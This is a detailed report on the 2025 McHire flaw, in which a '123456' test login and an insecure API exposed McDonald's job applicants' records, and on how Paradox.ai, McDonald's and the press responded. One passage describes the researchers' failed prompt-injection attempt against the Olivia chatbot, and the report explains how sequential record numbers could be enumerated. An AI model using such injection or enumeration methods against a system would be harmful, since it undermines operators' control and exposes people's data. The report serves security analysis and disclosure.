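# The McHire flaw: how it was disclosed and how Paradox.ai and McDonald's responded

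## The flaw, the report and the repair, 30 June to 1 July 2025

Most McDonald's franchisees, who independently own their restaurants, hire staff through the recruitment website McHire. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot that asks for their contact details and the shifts they can work, then gives them a personality test. Paradox.ai built and runs McHire. The company makes hiring chatbots for many Fortune 500 firms, according to the security journalist Krebs (2025).

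On 30 June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, told Paradox.ai and McDonald's that anyone could get into McHire by typing "123456" as both username and password, and from there read the records of people who had applied for jobs at McDonald's. The record numbers ran past 64 million, the source of the figure in most of the headlines. Paradox.ai later said that the two men had opened seven records, five of them with personal details. Curry recounts in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that from the autumn of 2022 he and a group of friends, including Carroll, found flaws in the web systems of more than a dozen car brands, including one flaw that gave access to the records of every Ferrari customer.

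Researchers who find such flaws usually practise responsible disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing the details only after the fix. Bugcrowd's *What is Responsible Disclosure?*, a guide from a company that sells security testing, distinguishes this from a bug bounty program, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. An organisation can accept reports without paying for them, but it helps to publish a policy either way. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* recommends that the policy state which kinds of flaw it covers and, if there is a bounty, which reports qualify. In June 2025 Paradox.ai had no public address for such reports and had not yet launched a bounty program.

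### Two faults in one site

The researchers, Carroll and Curry, published the fullest account of the discovery, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on Carroll's website. They first took an interest in McHire after applicants complained on Reddit that Olivia was giving nonsensical answers. Carroll was also motivated by the use of a chatbot to screen new hires, which he told Wired was "uniquely dystopian", according to Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details*.

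They began by applying for a job at their local McDonald's. Olivia collected an email address, a phone number and a choice of shifts, then directed them to a personality test, where they had to mark phrases such as "enjoys overtime" as "Me" or "Not Me". The application then stalled, apparently until a human could review it.

While it was stuck, the researchers tried prompt injection on the chatbot, which means typing text that a language model may treat as instructions from its operator, to make it do something the operator didn't intend. The attempt failed. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* gives Paradox.ai some credit for this, but the researchers' explanation was that Olivia seemed to choose from a list of pre-set responses "or something similar", and that the applicants' side of the site used no interesting APIs (an API is the interface through which a web page requests data from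 a server). An attacker can do very little with a bot that only picks from fixed answers, so the failed attempt is poor evidence of careful security elsewhere.

Carroll and Curry next tried the page where restaurant owners log in. It directs McDonald's users to single sign-on, a login through the company's central accounts, but it also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". That link led to a username and password form. Heise online's *Data leak at McDonald's and the AI company Paradox commissioned for recruitment* points out that the form had no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Carroll and Curry typed "123456" into both boxes "without much thought", and the login worked.

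They had entered a forgotten test account. It made them administrators of a restaurant that existed only inside McHire, whose listed employees all worked for Paradox.ai. They could now see how the software worked from an employer's side, but they had not yet reached anybody's private data, and they write that this annoyed them.

So they applied for one of the test restaurant's vacancies and watched their application arrive. The employer's page fetched each candidate's details through an API, in a request that identified the candidate by a number called the "lead_id". Theirs was about 64,185,742. They lowered the number and sent the request again. The server returned the details, including contact information, of a real person who had applied to McDonald's.

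This fault is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from American and Australian security agencies, defines it as a case in which an application uses an identifier to fetch a record directly and fails to check properly whether the person asking has the right to it. McHire lacked a simple check of whether the applicant had applied to the restaurant in question. Because McHire numbered its records in sequence, an intruder did not need to guess the identifiers and could use a short program to count down from 64 million.

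McHire's API had neither of the two defences the advisory recommends, which are to check authorisation on every request that touches sensitive data and to replace guessable numbers with long random identifiers. Programmers argued over the second defence on Hacker News, in the thread under nan60's *'123456' password exposed chats for 64M McDonald's job applicants*. One reader thought sequential numbers were perfectly acceptable as long as the server checks who is asking, since identifiers leak eventually anyway. Another replied that random identifiers would have cut the rate at which a thief could collect records from hundreds a second to almost none. The authorisation check repairs the flaw, while random identifiers limit the damage if someone forgets the check. CISA likewise recommends random identifiers but warns developers against relying on them for security.

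Together, the two faults exposed strangers' records to anyone with a web browser. Each would have been far less dangerous alone. If the API had checked its requests, someone using the "123456" login would have reached only a dummy restaurant. With a secure login, the API would still have exposed the records, but only to people who already had a McHire account, such as restaurant managers.

Some readers doubted that the second fault was really a fault. In another Hacker News thread, preserved on the mirror site frontpage, one argued that the weak login was the whole problem, because the researchers had logged in as a highly privileged user and seen what such a user may see. But the test account was an administrator of a single restaurant, not of McHire as a whole, and as another reader answered, nobody would expect that role to come with access to every applicant in the world. Changing the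 password alone would have shut out Carroll and Curry but left the API open to every legitimate user of the site.

Neither fault lay in the AI. Olivia revealed no applicant data in conversation, and a hiring site with a plain web form, the same login and the same API would have exposed its applicants in the same way. Weak default logins are an old problem, and CISA had described IDORs as common two years before anyone tried one on McHire. "The issue here isn't the AI itself," Kobi Nissan, who heads the data-privacy company MineOS, said in SC Media's *McDonald's 'McHire' chatbot records accessed via '123456' password*. He blamed a lack of basic security hygiene and governance, and also saw the incident as a warning to companies that rush AI into use without oversight. That warning fits less well, because Paradox.ai says nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, well before the current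 rush began.

Carroll and Curry list what the API returned for each applicant:

- name, email address, phone number and address;
- the state of the application, with every change of state and everything the applicant had entered, such as available shifts;
- an authentication token, a string of characters that would let its holder log in to the applicants' side of McHire as that person.

The token is the most serious item on the list. An intruder could have used it to read the applicant's raw conversation with Olivia and, the researchers presume, other information. They do not say that they used one. The accounts differ on addresses. Paradox.ai's description of the five records with personal details mentions IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, but not postal addresses. The contact details might have been enough for fraud. Heise online suggests that a criminal could write to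 applicants in the name of McDonald's and ask for further details before a supposed hiring. People waiting to hear about a job have good reason to reply.

### Finding someone to tell

Carroll and Curry write that they began disclosure as soon as they understood the possible impact. They found no public contact for security reports and "had to resort to emailing random people". Paradox.ai did have a security page, with the slogan "We worry about security, so you don't have to". A reader in the thread that nan60 started quoted the slogan and linked to an archived copy of the page from February 2025. The researchers complained that the page offered reassurance but no contact for reports. The slogan still heads the current page, which now includes an address for the security team.

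Responsible disclosure depends on having an address for reports, though a missing one may look like a small lapse beside a password of "123456". A finder who cannot reach the right person must give up, publish, or write to strangers and hope that one of them forwards the message. In its advisory, CISA tells software makers to set up a disclosure program, partly so that they can verify and fix what outsiders find. Finding the right contact can also take days. In 2024, Curry, Carroll and others found a way to take control of Kia cars. The log that Curry published in *Hacking Kia* begins with an email asking where to report a vulnerability, and the answer took nearly three days.

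The guesswork soon worked. The emails went to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at the same time and reached the appropriate people. Although the two researchers had just made fun of Paradox.ai's security page, they credit the company with then engaging with them, fixing the vulnerability promptly and committing to look for others.

### How long the repair took

The researchers' post ends with a log in Eastern Time. The intervals in the last column follow from its entries.

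| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June, 5:46 pm | Carroll and Curry report the flaws to Paradox.ai and McDonald's | |
| 30 June, 6:24 pm | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details | 38 minutes |
| 30 June, 7:31 pm | The "123456" login no longer works | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 1 July, 9:44 pm | Carroll and Curry ask about progress | 27 hours 58 minutes |
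| 1 July, 10:18 pm | Paradox.ai confirms that it has resolved the issues | 28 hours 32 minutes |

McDonald's, Paradox.ai's customer, replied first. The log has no entry for a first reply from Paradox.ai, but someone there must have acted that evening, because the login stopped working 67 minutes after McDonald's replied.

Later accounts seem to disagree about how quickly the flaws were fixed. In its statement of 9 July, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai said that it had resolved the issue "within a few hours" by revoking the login and patching the API. McDonald's told Wired, in a statement quoted by SC Media, that the issue was fixed on the day it was reported. Computing wrote that the fix took two days. SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* gave more precise dates, reporting that the login was disabled on 30 June and that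 both flaws were confirmed fixed on 1 July.

These can all be true, because there were two repairs and the log records a time for only one of them. The login had stopped working by 7:31 pm on 30 June. The entry for 10:18 pm on 1 July records when Paradox.ai told the researchers that the work was finished, so it could have patched the API at any time before that. McDonald's "same day" is true of both faults only if Paradox.ai patched the API before midnight, a little over six hours after the report, and "a few hours" suggests that evening too. Computing's "two days" makes sense if it counts calendar dates up to the confirmation, which came a little over one day after the report.

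According to the log, Paradox.ai's confirmation came 34 minutes after the researchers asked for news. That is very little time to write, test and release a patch to a live system, so more likely the patch was already in place and nobody had told them. This is an inference, and Carroll and Curry could not easily check it because they had lost the account through which they had found the flaw. Neither company's statement gives a clock time. *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, in Communications of the ACM, repeats the first three times in the log, but it relies on an outside expert with no evident source other than the researchers.

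After the login stopped working and before the patch, outsiders no longer had an easy way in, but anyone with a working McHire account could still have requested other restaurants' applicant records by number. That gap lasted a few hours at most if Paradox.ai's account is right, but more than a day if the patch came just before the confirmation.

Even on the slower reading, the repair was fast compared with one in the researchers' earlier work. Their group reported a flaw to Kia on 11 June 2024, wrote again several times, and heard on 14 August, about nine weeks after the report, that the company had fixed it. The comparison is rough, because a car maker's systems are probably harder to change than a hiring site's, but 28 hours is a good result for a report that began with emails to random people.

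Carroll and Curry kept the matter private until after the confirmation. The story became public on Wednesday 9 July, nine days after they reported the flaw. Krebs credits Wired with reporting it first, and a reader's comment under Schneier's *Poor Password Choices* (2025) dates Wired's article to 9 July. Paradox.ai published its statement that day, and the researchers published their post the same week.

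## Paradox.ai's statement of 9 July 2025 and its record counts

Paradox.ai wrote *Responsible Security Update* for its clients and published it on the company blog. It refers to McDonald's only as "one organization" and to the password, "123456", only as "a legacy password". The rest of the statement is more candid.

### What the company admitted and denied

Paradox.ai had tightened its password rules after creating the test account but never changed that account's password. Nobody had logged in since 2019, and the company said the account "frankly, should have been decommissioned". It also admitted that its penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weak points, had missed the fault in the API.

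Paradox.ai's most damaging admission is that its security tests missed the flaw. Any company can forget an account, but testers routinely look for IDORs, and Carroll and Curry found this one in what they call "a cursory security review of a few hours". Paradox.ai did not say who ran the tests or whether they covered the side of McHire that restaurants use. Testers who saw only the applicants' side, where Carroll and Curry found nothing of interest, would have had little chance of finding the flaw.

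Krebs asked how the company had passed the ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II security audits, which it announced in February 2019. Paradox.ai answered that at the time it did not hold its contractors to the standards it applied internally, and that this had since changed. That answer would make sense if a contractor had set up the test account, but Paradox.ai did not say so. The auditors may also have finished before the account existed. Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted in Communications of the ACM, says it was created in 2019, and the San Antonio Observer's *AI Recruiter Interviews Are Here And Job Seekers Aren’t Always Ready* gives the same year for McDonald's first use of the platform. If so, the auditors could not have found the account, but the company still failed to find it in the six years that followed.

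Paradox.ai wrote that nobody had leaked candidates' information online. No source disputes this, but sources differ on whether to use the word "leak". Carroll and Curry put "Leaking" in the title of their post, while SecurityWeek changed its headline because no information had leaked online. Paradox.ai also denied that the flaw had exposed "sensitive personal information, such as Social Security numbers", and the researchers don't list any such numbers. But the company was evidently using "sensitive" in a narrow sense that excludes names, email addresses and phone numbers.

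Third, Paradox.ai denied that the incident had affected any other client. Each client has its own "instance", a separate copy of the system. The company did not say whether the other copies had the same fault in their APIs. If they ran the same code, they may well have had it, and "not impacted" would then mean only that nobody had exploited it there.

Paradox.ai promised an easy way to contact its security team and a bug bounty program. "We take responsibility for this issue. Full stop," it wrote. Its chief legal officer, Stephanie King, told Wired, "We do not take this matter lightly ..." and added, "We own this," according to the TechRepublic article *Fast Food, Weak Passwords* (Bernard, 2025).

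Neither the statement nor King's published remarks mention telling the applicants whose records the researchers had opened. Some of them may have first learned of the exposure from the researchers. According to Malwarebytes' *McDonald’s AI bot spills data on job applicants* (2025), Carroll and Curry checked that the records were genuine by contacting applicants, who confirmed that they had applied.

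### Seven records, five people

Paradox.ai said the researchers, Carroll and Curry, downloaded seven chat interaction records, its term for stored exchanges with Olivia. Five belonged to candidates in the United States and included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The other two held no personal details. The researchers give no count in their own post, but nothing in it conflicts with Paradox.ai's figure.

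Press coverage included two counts because Paradox.ai used both. The company mentions five candidates in the summary at the top of its statement, seven records further down, and "five chats in total that had candidate information within" near the end. PC Gamer's *McDonalds serves up super size AI botch with a 'McHire' platform* and Computing gave both figures. SecurityWeek wrote that the researchers had accessed the chats of five applicants, which is also correct.

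Other accounts omitted the qualification. The AI Incident Database's *McHire* page and the San Antonio Observer both report Paradox.ai as stating that the researchers accessed only five records. Communications of the ACM attributes the claim that they viewed only five to McDonald's. The error doesn't affect anyone's privacy, since the two missing records contained no personal details, but those two are the only published examples of the kind of record that, according to Paradox.ai, made up most of the system.

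### What the figure of 64 million counts

The figure of 64 million comes from the record number of the researchers' own test application, about 64,185,742, and nobody has published a count of 64 million people. If records were numbered consecutively from 1, McHire had created about 64.2 million of them by 30 June 2025.

If the records were numbered in the usual way, 64.2 million is the maximum, and the true number of records may be lower. Databases often skip numbers, for instance when the system reserves one for an entry it then fails to save, and they don't normally reuse the numbers of deleted records. The count may not have started at 1. Some records were tests, including the researchers' application to the dummy restaurant. The number of people is probably lower still, because someone who applied to three restaurants, or reapplied a year later, may well have several records.

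The size of the total also suggests that there are more records than people. If McDonald's began using the platform in 2019, 64 million records is roughly ten million a year, and 64 million people would be nearly a fifth of the population of the United States. Repeat applications and abandoned chats explain the number more easily, although that many applicants is not impossible for an employer that hires constantly and, as INCIBE's *Security flaw in McDonald’s AI recruitment system exposes data* reports, had applicants in different countries among those affected.

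Carroll and Curry did not settle on a unit themselves. Their title has 64 million "job applications", their introduction has "more than 64 million applicants", and further down they write of access to every "chat interaction". Other writers picked one of these or chose their own:

- The OECD's *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents, has "over 64 million job applicants".
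- ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* (2025) counts applications.
- Bernard has "an estimated 64 million chat logs".
- INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has "up to 64 million job applications".

INCIBE rightly qualifies the figure with "up to". PC Gamer's "records" is the safest noun because it does not imply that each number stands for a different person or a finished application.

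Paradox.ai's statement disputed what the records held, but not how many there were. It said that most of them "were not tied to a candidate in the system" and contained no personal information. *AI Hiring Bot at McDonald's Exposes Applicants' Data* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarises Wired's story, reports the company as saying that only a fraction of the records contained personal information. Perhaps many people opened a chat with Olivia and left before giving a name. If the company is right, fewer than half of the records held personal details, which could mean 300,000 records or almost 32 million. Paradox.ai had the database and could presumably have counted them, but it published no total.

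Five of the seven downloaded records contained personal details, which allows a rough test of the claim. If exactly half of all records had such details and the researchers drew seven at random, the chance of getting five or more with details would be (21 + 7 + 1) / 128, or about 23 per cent. If only a quarter of all records had them, the chance would be about 1.3 per cent.

However, Carroll and Curry did not choose the records at random. They started from their own new record and counted down, so they may have seen mostly recent chats, and Paradox.ai may have removed the details from older ones. They may also have continued until they found enough genuine applicants to be sure of the flaw. Seven records chosen this way cannot refute the company's claim, but they do not support it either.

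### Chats or applications

Paradox.ai conceded that the researchers may briefly have had access to the system containing all chat interactions "(NOT job applications)". The distinction is small on McHire, because people apply by chatting with Olivia. According to Carroll and Curry, the API returned contact details, the state of each candidacy and whatever the candidate had entered, which most applicants would consider their application.

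The company has a stronger case if it means that many chats never led to an application, or that it kept other documents elsewhere. Bernard lists job histories and résumé information among the exposed data, but neither Paradox.ai nor the researchers do.

The company and the researchers also describe the data differently:

| Data | Returned by the API, according to Carroll and Curry | In the five records, according to Paradox.ai |
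|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, phone number | Yes | Yes |
| IP address | Not listed | Yes |
| Address | Yes | Not listed |
| State of the application and the candidate's entries | Yes | Not listed |
| Login token | Yes | Not listed |

The two lists differ partly because the researchers described what the API could return for any applicant, while Paradox.ai described what five particular records included. The researchers say that when they applied, Olivia asked for an email address and a phone number but not a home address, so the home address field may have been empty in all five records. Computing nevertheless reports that the records the researchers checked included physical addresses. Gal Diskin of the security company Delinea, quoted in Communications of the ACM, lists both home and IP addresses, apparently by combining the researchers' list with Paradox.ai's.

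An empty field is a poor explanation for why the statement does not mention the token, because the system creates the token rather than the applicant. The token lets applicants return to their conversations. Paradox.ai may not have considered it candidate information, and its statement neither confirmed nor denied that the API had returned tokens. This gap is more serious than the one about addresses, because an intruder with a token would not have been limited to the data the API returned.

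### Whether anyone else got in

Paradox.ai said it was "confident, based on our records" that no third party except the researchers had accessed the test account. A piece in Communications of the ACM raised the concern that a criminal group could have got in at any time over the previous six years. If Paradox.ai's records include every login since 2019, they address that concern, but only for the test account.

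The API fault was open to far more people than the test account was. Carroll and Curry write that it was available to "anyone else with a McHire account and access to any inbox", presumably meaning the page where a restaurant reads its candidates' conversations. A restaurant manager could have requested other restaurants' records without using the test account, as could a thief with the password of a manager or a Paradox.ai employee. Krebs reports that malware stole a batch of passwords from one of the company's developers at the end of June 2025. The test account's login history would not show any such access.

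Paradox.ai wrote in the summary of its statement that five candidates "had information viewed because of this incident" and that only the researchers had viewed it. If "this incident" means what Carroll and Curry did on 30 June, the claim is true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether anybody else had used the same fault before them.

Some reports broadened the assurance from one account to all the records. PC Gamer kept close to the original, reporting a spokesperson's assurance that nobody else had accessed the "123456" account. Bernard wrote that Paradox.ai had confirmed that only the two researchers had accessed the data, and Today's General Counsel attributed much the same claim to McDonald's. Malwarebytes found no indication that criminals had discovered the flaw before the repair, but cautioned that "it might have been" discovered.

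Better evidence would come from the API's logs, provided that they recorded which account requested which record, and when. An investigator could look for accounts that had requested candidates' records from restaurants they had no connection to, or had requested long runs of consecutively numbered records. The first test would raise false alarms because some managers run several restaurants, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to request thousands of records in numerical order. A published finding would need to state when the fault first appeared and the date of the oldest surviving log, because nobody could rule out misuse between the fault's appearance and the start of the logs.

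Paradox.ai's statement did not mention API logs, and such logs may not exist. A reader who commented under Krebs's article noted that companies may not log API requests the way they log ordinary use of a site, or may never check those logs for abuse. The statement also did not say whether an outside firm had examined the company's systems. When Communications of the ACM asked about the incident later in 2025, the company referred the magazine to its published response and made no other comment.

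## McDonald's response and the press coverage, July 2025

McDonald's sent its response to Wired, which broke the story, and other outlets quoted it. The company said it was "disappointed by this unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider, Paradox.ai" and had ordered Paradox.ai to fix the flaw as soon as it learned of it. Paradox.ai fixed it the same day. According to SC Media, McDonald's also told Wired that it would continue to hold its suppliers to its data protection standards.

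The word "continue" implies that McDonald's was already doing this. But the quoted passages mention no check it had made on Paradox.ai, so outsiders cannot tell whether its standards were too weak to rule out the password "123456" or whether it had failed to enforce them. The passages also contain no advice for applicants and no promise to contact the people whose details the researchers had opened. Malwarebytes suggested that worried applicants start by checking the vendor's advice, but none of the coverage reports any from McDonald's. The company did not answer questions from SC Media in July or from Communications of the ACM later in the year.

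Several outlets credited McDonald's with the fix. Malwarebytes praised it for fixing the flaw promptly, and Security Boulevard's *McDonald's Hiring Bot* called it good news that McDonald's had dealt with the problem. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk* says McDonald's itself disabled the test account. Carroll and Curry credit Paradox.ai, which owned both the account and the code. McDonald's may have made Paradox.ai act faster, but Carroll and Curry had written to both companies at the same time, so Paradox.ai did not need McDonald's to tell it about the flaw.

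### Who should have found the account

Paradox.ai, the supplier, has said that the account with the password "123456" was its own. In August, Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, wrongly told his readers that "McDonald's chose the password '123456' for a major corporate system." Readers soon brought up Paradox.ai in the comments. One noted that Wired's article first mentions the company only around the fifth paragraph, which may explain the mistake.

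Communications of the ACM asked several security specialists whether McDonald's should have noticed the flaw. Tony Smales, chief technology officer of the consultancy ThinOps, gave the most detailed answer. He described Paradox.ai as the "data processor", the party that handles personal data on another's behalf. Its staff had created the account for internal testing and left it in the live system, so the first duty of care lay with Paradox.ai once real applicants' data arrived. He called McDonald's the "data controller", the party that decides what the data is for. In his view, McDonald's should have demanded proof that no default passwords remained before McHire went live.

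Smales also made the best argument in McDonald's favour. McDonald's users reached McHire through the company's single sign-on, and the test account was outside that system. A McDonald's administrator who reviewed every account the company controlled would not have found it. Smales concluded that the fault lay with Paradox.ai's process for managing logins and not with McDonald's.

Two of the magazine's other experts described common failures that fit this case less well. Adam Pilton of Heimdal Security said that default passwords often stay in place because customer and supplier each assume the other will change them. Temi Adebambo, head of security at Microsoft Gaming, drew on 15 years in consulting to explain that contractors install a system with its default password so that the whole team can work on it, and the customer is supposed to change the password at the handover. But Paradox.ai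 kept this account for its own staff instead of handing it over, and there is no sign that McDonald's knew the account existed.

The proof that Smales wanted might not have helped. A check before the launch would have caught the account only if Paradox.ai had already created it, which is uncertain because the launch and the account both date from 2019. Ermis Catevatis of Hiring Branch, which makes AI tools for assessing job skills, told the magazine that standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 set out the controls missing from McHire, including regular reviews to disable dormant accounts with high privileges. Paradox.ai had passed audits under both standards, so certificates would not have settled the matter. McDonald's would have needed to ask for the results of checks repeated every year or so.

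A simple test for weak passwords would have taken little effort. SC Media cites a 2023 analysis by the security company Outpost24 of 1.8 million logins for administrators' pages, collected by password-stealing malware. The analysis ranked "admin" as the weakest password and "123456" as the second weakest. Any tool that tries common passwords would have found "123456" almost at once.

The experts' argument concerns the password. McDonald's defence is much weaker on the second fault, because restaurant managers who logged in properly, through single sign-on, used the same API that exposed strangers' records. McDonald's could have hired a tester to run an ordinary check of whether one restaurant's login could be used to read another restaurant's applications. Paradox.ai is to blame for writing the faulty code and for missing the fault in its own tests, but McDonald's did not need access to Paradox.ai's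 internal accounts to find it.

None of the magazine's experts mentions the franchisees, who own the restaurants and do the hiring, and so may share the controller's duties. But the owner of two or three restaurants can hardly audit a software company, so there is more reason to expect McDonald's to do it. Bernard cites unnamed critics who similarly say it is a serious lapse for any company that uses AI in hiring to hand over millions of people's data without verifying the supplier's security.

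### Reporting flaws to McDonald's

In August 2025 a researcher known as BobDaHacker published flaws in McDonald's other systems. The researcher had started with the company's mobile app while trying to claim free chicken nuggets. SC Media's *McDonald's portals impacted by significant vulnerabilities*, a summary of a report in The Register, says the app let people order free food because the server did not check the orders. Other flaws let junior employees into portals meant for executives and let anyone edit a site that sets standards for restaurants.

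The most striking faults were in the Feel-Good Design Hub, a store of marketing material for staff and agencies in 120 countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Security researcher driven by free nuggets unearths McDonald's security flaw*, the site checked its password in the visitor's browser, where it could be bypassed. McDonald's took three months to replace that check with proper accounts. BobDaHacker then changed "login" to "register" in the web address, created an account and received its password in plain text.

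BobDaHacker also had trouble finding someone at McDonald's to tell about the flaws. The company had published a security.txt file, which lists a website's contact for security reports, but removed it two months later, and the archived copy BobDaHacker found was out of date. BobDaHacker then phoned headquarters, where callers are asked to name the person they want, and gave the names of security staff from LinkedIn until someone important enough called back. McDonald's fixed most of the flaws but did not set up a lasting channel for reports. It also let go a friend of BobDaHacker's who had helped investigate the flaws.

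This is BobDaHacker's own account, but the Tom's Hardware reporter looked for a security.txt file and a disclosure policy and found neither. McDonald's appears to have been hard to reach before. Nextgov's *Researcher Discovers Way to Pilfer McDonald's Users' Passwords* (2017) reports that Tijme Gommers found a way to steal customers' passwords from the McDonald's website, wrote to the company several times around Christmas, got no reply and published on 6 January. Other security researchers criticised him for not waiting the customary 30 days or more. Reporting a flaw can be much easier. Earlier in 2025, BobDaHacker had reported flaws to Lovense, a maker of app-controlled sex toys, through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies, and received $3,000, according to Engadget's *A Lovense security flaw may be letting people take over accounts*.

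McDonald's gave outsiders no dependable way to reach the right person about a security flaw. It had replied to Carroll and Curry within 38 minutes, most likely because they were lucky with the addresses they guessed. Once a report reached the right person, McDonald's could act quickly.

TechRadar's story on BobDaHacker, *They weren't lovin' it*, mentioned the "123456" password and suggested systemic weakness at McDonald's. McHire is poor evidence for that, because Paradox.ai built and ran it, and the systems BobDaHacker described were all different ones. But the August findings make McDonald's promise about suppliers less reassuring, since some of its own sites fell well short of any standard it could reasonably impose on others.

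### Wired's story and the headlines

Much of the later coverage repeats what Carroll told Wired. *Hackers Access Personal Data of Millions of McDonald’s Job Applicants* (James, 2025) quotes him as saying that within half an hour of starting a job application, the two men had "full access to virtually every application" ever made to McDonald's. Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) has a section headed "A 30-Minute Hack", while the researchers' own post describes a review lasting a few hours. Both can be right if they got in after 30 minutes and spent the remaining time working out what they had found. Carroll's description of the applications is too broad, because McHire held only those made through McHire, and McDonald's was hiring people long before it existed.

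AI Magazine (2025) quoted another much-repeated warning, about fraud, which said the people in these records were "eager and waiting for emails back". The data would have suited a payroll scam, in which a criminal posing as a recruiter could ask for bank details to set up wages or identity documents for a background check. Paradox.ai said the flaw exposed no Social Security numbers, but this is limited reassurance because a thief with the contact details could have asked applicants for them.

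Many headlines overstated what had happened. The flaw made records readable, and as far as anyone knows, Carroll and Curry opened seven of them. Stahie (2025), in *McHire.com*, a post for the security company Bitdefender, has "Leaked Data on 64 Million Job Applicants" in the headline, which calls the exposure a leak and counts each record number as a person. The post's first sentence uses the more accurate word "exposed". According to James's headline, hackers accessed the data of millions, but his article says only that the records were vulnerable. *PR Roundup*, in the public relations trade publication PRNEWS, ran the item under "McDonald's Hiring Bot Hacked", though the attempt to manipulate the bot had failed.

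The researchers share the blame for this, because their own title includes the word "Leaking". PC Gamer's headline was both lively and careful, referring to access to "64 million candidate chats".

The most misleading version came a month later in *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2025) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, which advises victims of identity theft. It said that "identity criminals" had guessed the password, and blamed the breach partly on malware that had stolen a developer's passwords, a separate matter that Krebs had reported in July. An applicant who read this would reasonably conclude that criminals had their data, but no evidence supports that.

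SecurityWeek corrected its headline by removing the word "leaked", but its opening sentence still wrongly refers to over 64 million applicants instead of applications. The news site BleepingComputer seems to have corrected that second error. The Hacker News thread that nan60 started gives BleepingComputer's headline with "job applicants", while ThaiCERT's link to the same story ends in "job-chatbot-applications". The link does not show when or why BleepingComputer made the change.

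### The label "AI incident"

Two public registers list the case as an AI incident. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it on the grounds that Olivia collected sensitive data, a weak password let outsiders reach it, and the AI system's part in collecting and storing the data was "central to the incident". An AI program wrote this explanation, which omits the fault in the API, and the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view.

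The argument is weak because any system that collects and stores data is central to a breach of that data. William Leichter of the security company PointGuard AI offered a better reason to connect the case with AI. He told Security Boulevard that hype drives organisations to deploy new technology fast and sideline their security staff. But he also said the problem "isn't unique to AI", and compared it with the early rush to cloud storage, when developers uploaded sensitive data without a password. His explanation would fit McHire if Paradox.ai had built the site in a hurry, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

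The OECD entry also classes the case as an incident rather than a hazard, which is the monitor's term for an event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Five people lost some privacy when the researchers opened their records, but harm to everyone else in the system remained a possibility, so "hazard" would better describe the case for the millions in the entry's title.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, number 1179, describes both faults and qualifies its summary with "reportedly" and "allegedly". However, it lists Paradox.ai and McDonald's each as both developer and deployer of the system. A count of the database's incidents by developer would therefore include this one under McDonald's, which did not build McHire.

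## Later findings about Paradox.ai and its promises, from July 2025 to 2026

On 17 July 2025, eight days after Paradox.ai published its statement, the journalist Brian Krebs reported a second problem with passwords at the company. His article on Krebs on Security (2025) draws on stolen login details gathered by services that track data breaches. At the end of June, around the time Carroll and Curry got into McHire, malware on a device belonging to a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam stole his usernames and passwords for internal and outside services.

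### The stolen passwords

The malware, Nexus Stealer, is sold on criminal forums. It steals stored passwords and whatever the victim types into web forms. Services such as Intelligence X often recover and index the stolen data, so outsiders can sometimes see it. In this case, the malware took hundreds of passwords, mostly weak and many differing only in their endings. At some point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large clients, including Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi.

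A seven-digit password has only ten million possibilities, and Krebs points out that modern equipment can crack one almost instantly. One of his readers explained that this speed applies when an intruder has already stolen a company's file of encrypted passwords and can test unlimited guesses against it. A login page can lock the account after a few failures. The password's length hardly mattered here, because the malware copied it whole. Its reuse was more dangerous, since whoever held the password could try it on one client's account after another.

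Paradox.ai confirmed the theft to Krebs. It said the infected device belonged to the developer and the company had learned of the infection shortly afterwards. It said few of the passwords still worked, and most were on the device only because the developer had moved the contents of a password manager from an old computer. The company added that it had required single sign-on with two-factor authentication since 2020.

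That answer is reasonable for the clients' passwords, since an old seven-digit password is useless if those accounts now open only through single sign-on. It is unconvincing for the other stolen data, which included the developer's login for Paradox.ai's single sign-on system, run by the company Okta. The password for that login ended in "202506", which may stand for June 2025. If so, it was at most a few weeks old when the malware took it.

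The second check may not have helped either, because the malware also took cookies. A website stores a cookie in the browser after a successful login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the cookie can sometimes get in without passing either check. The developer's cookies for Okta and for Atlassian, a service for managing software projects, were set to expire in December 2025. Another reader cautioned that they could have stopped working sooner, since Okta's servers can reject a cookie before its expiry date, for instance if it arrives from an unexpected internet address or an administrator has cancelled it. Krebs does not report whether Paradox.ai had cancelled these cookies, or that anyone had used them.

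He reports that someone appears to have offered remote access to the developer's machine for sale. A buyer would have worked from the developer's own device and internet connection, where a check for unfamiliar addresses is least likely to help.

At the end of 2024, similar malware had already infected the Windows device of another Paradox.ai employee in Vietnam and taken, among other things, a login for GitHub, where programmers store code. Browser records from both devices showed repeated downloads of pirated films and television shows, which often come with malware disguised as software for playing them. Krebs says the source of the 2025 infection is unclear.

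### What the thefts say about an "isolated incident"

Krebs contrasts these findings with the company's position that the McHire lapse was, in his words, "an isolated incident". In its July statement, *Responsible Security Update*, the company made the narrower claim that the incident affected one client, and nothing in Krebs's article contradicts that. The malware was unrelated to the fault in McHire's API, McDonald's is not among the clients he names, and he presents no evidence that anyone used the stolen logins to take applicants' data from McHire or any other client's system.

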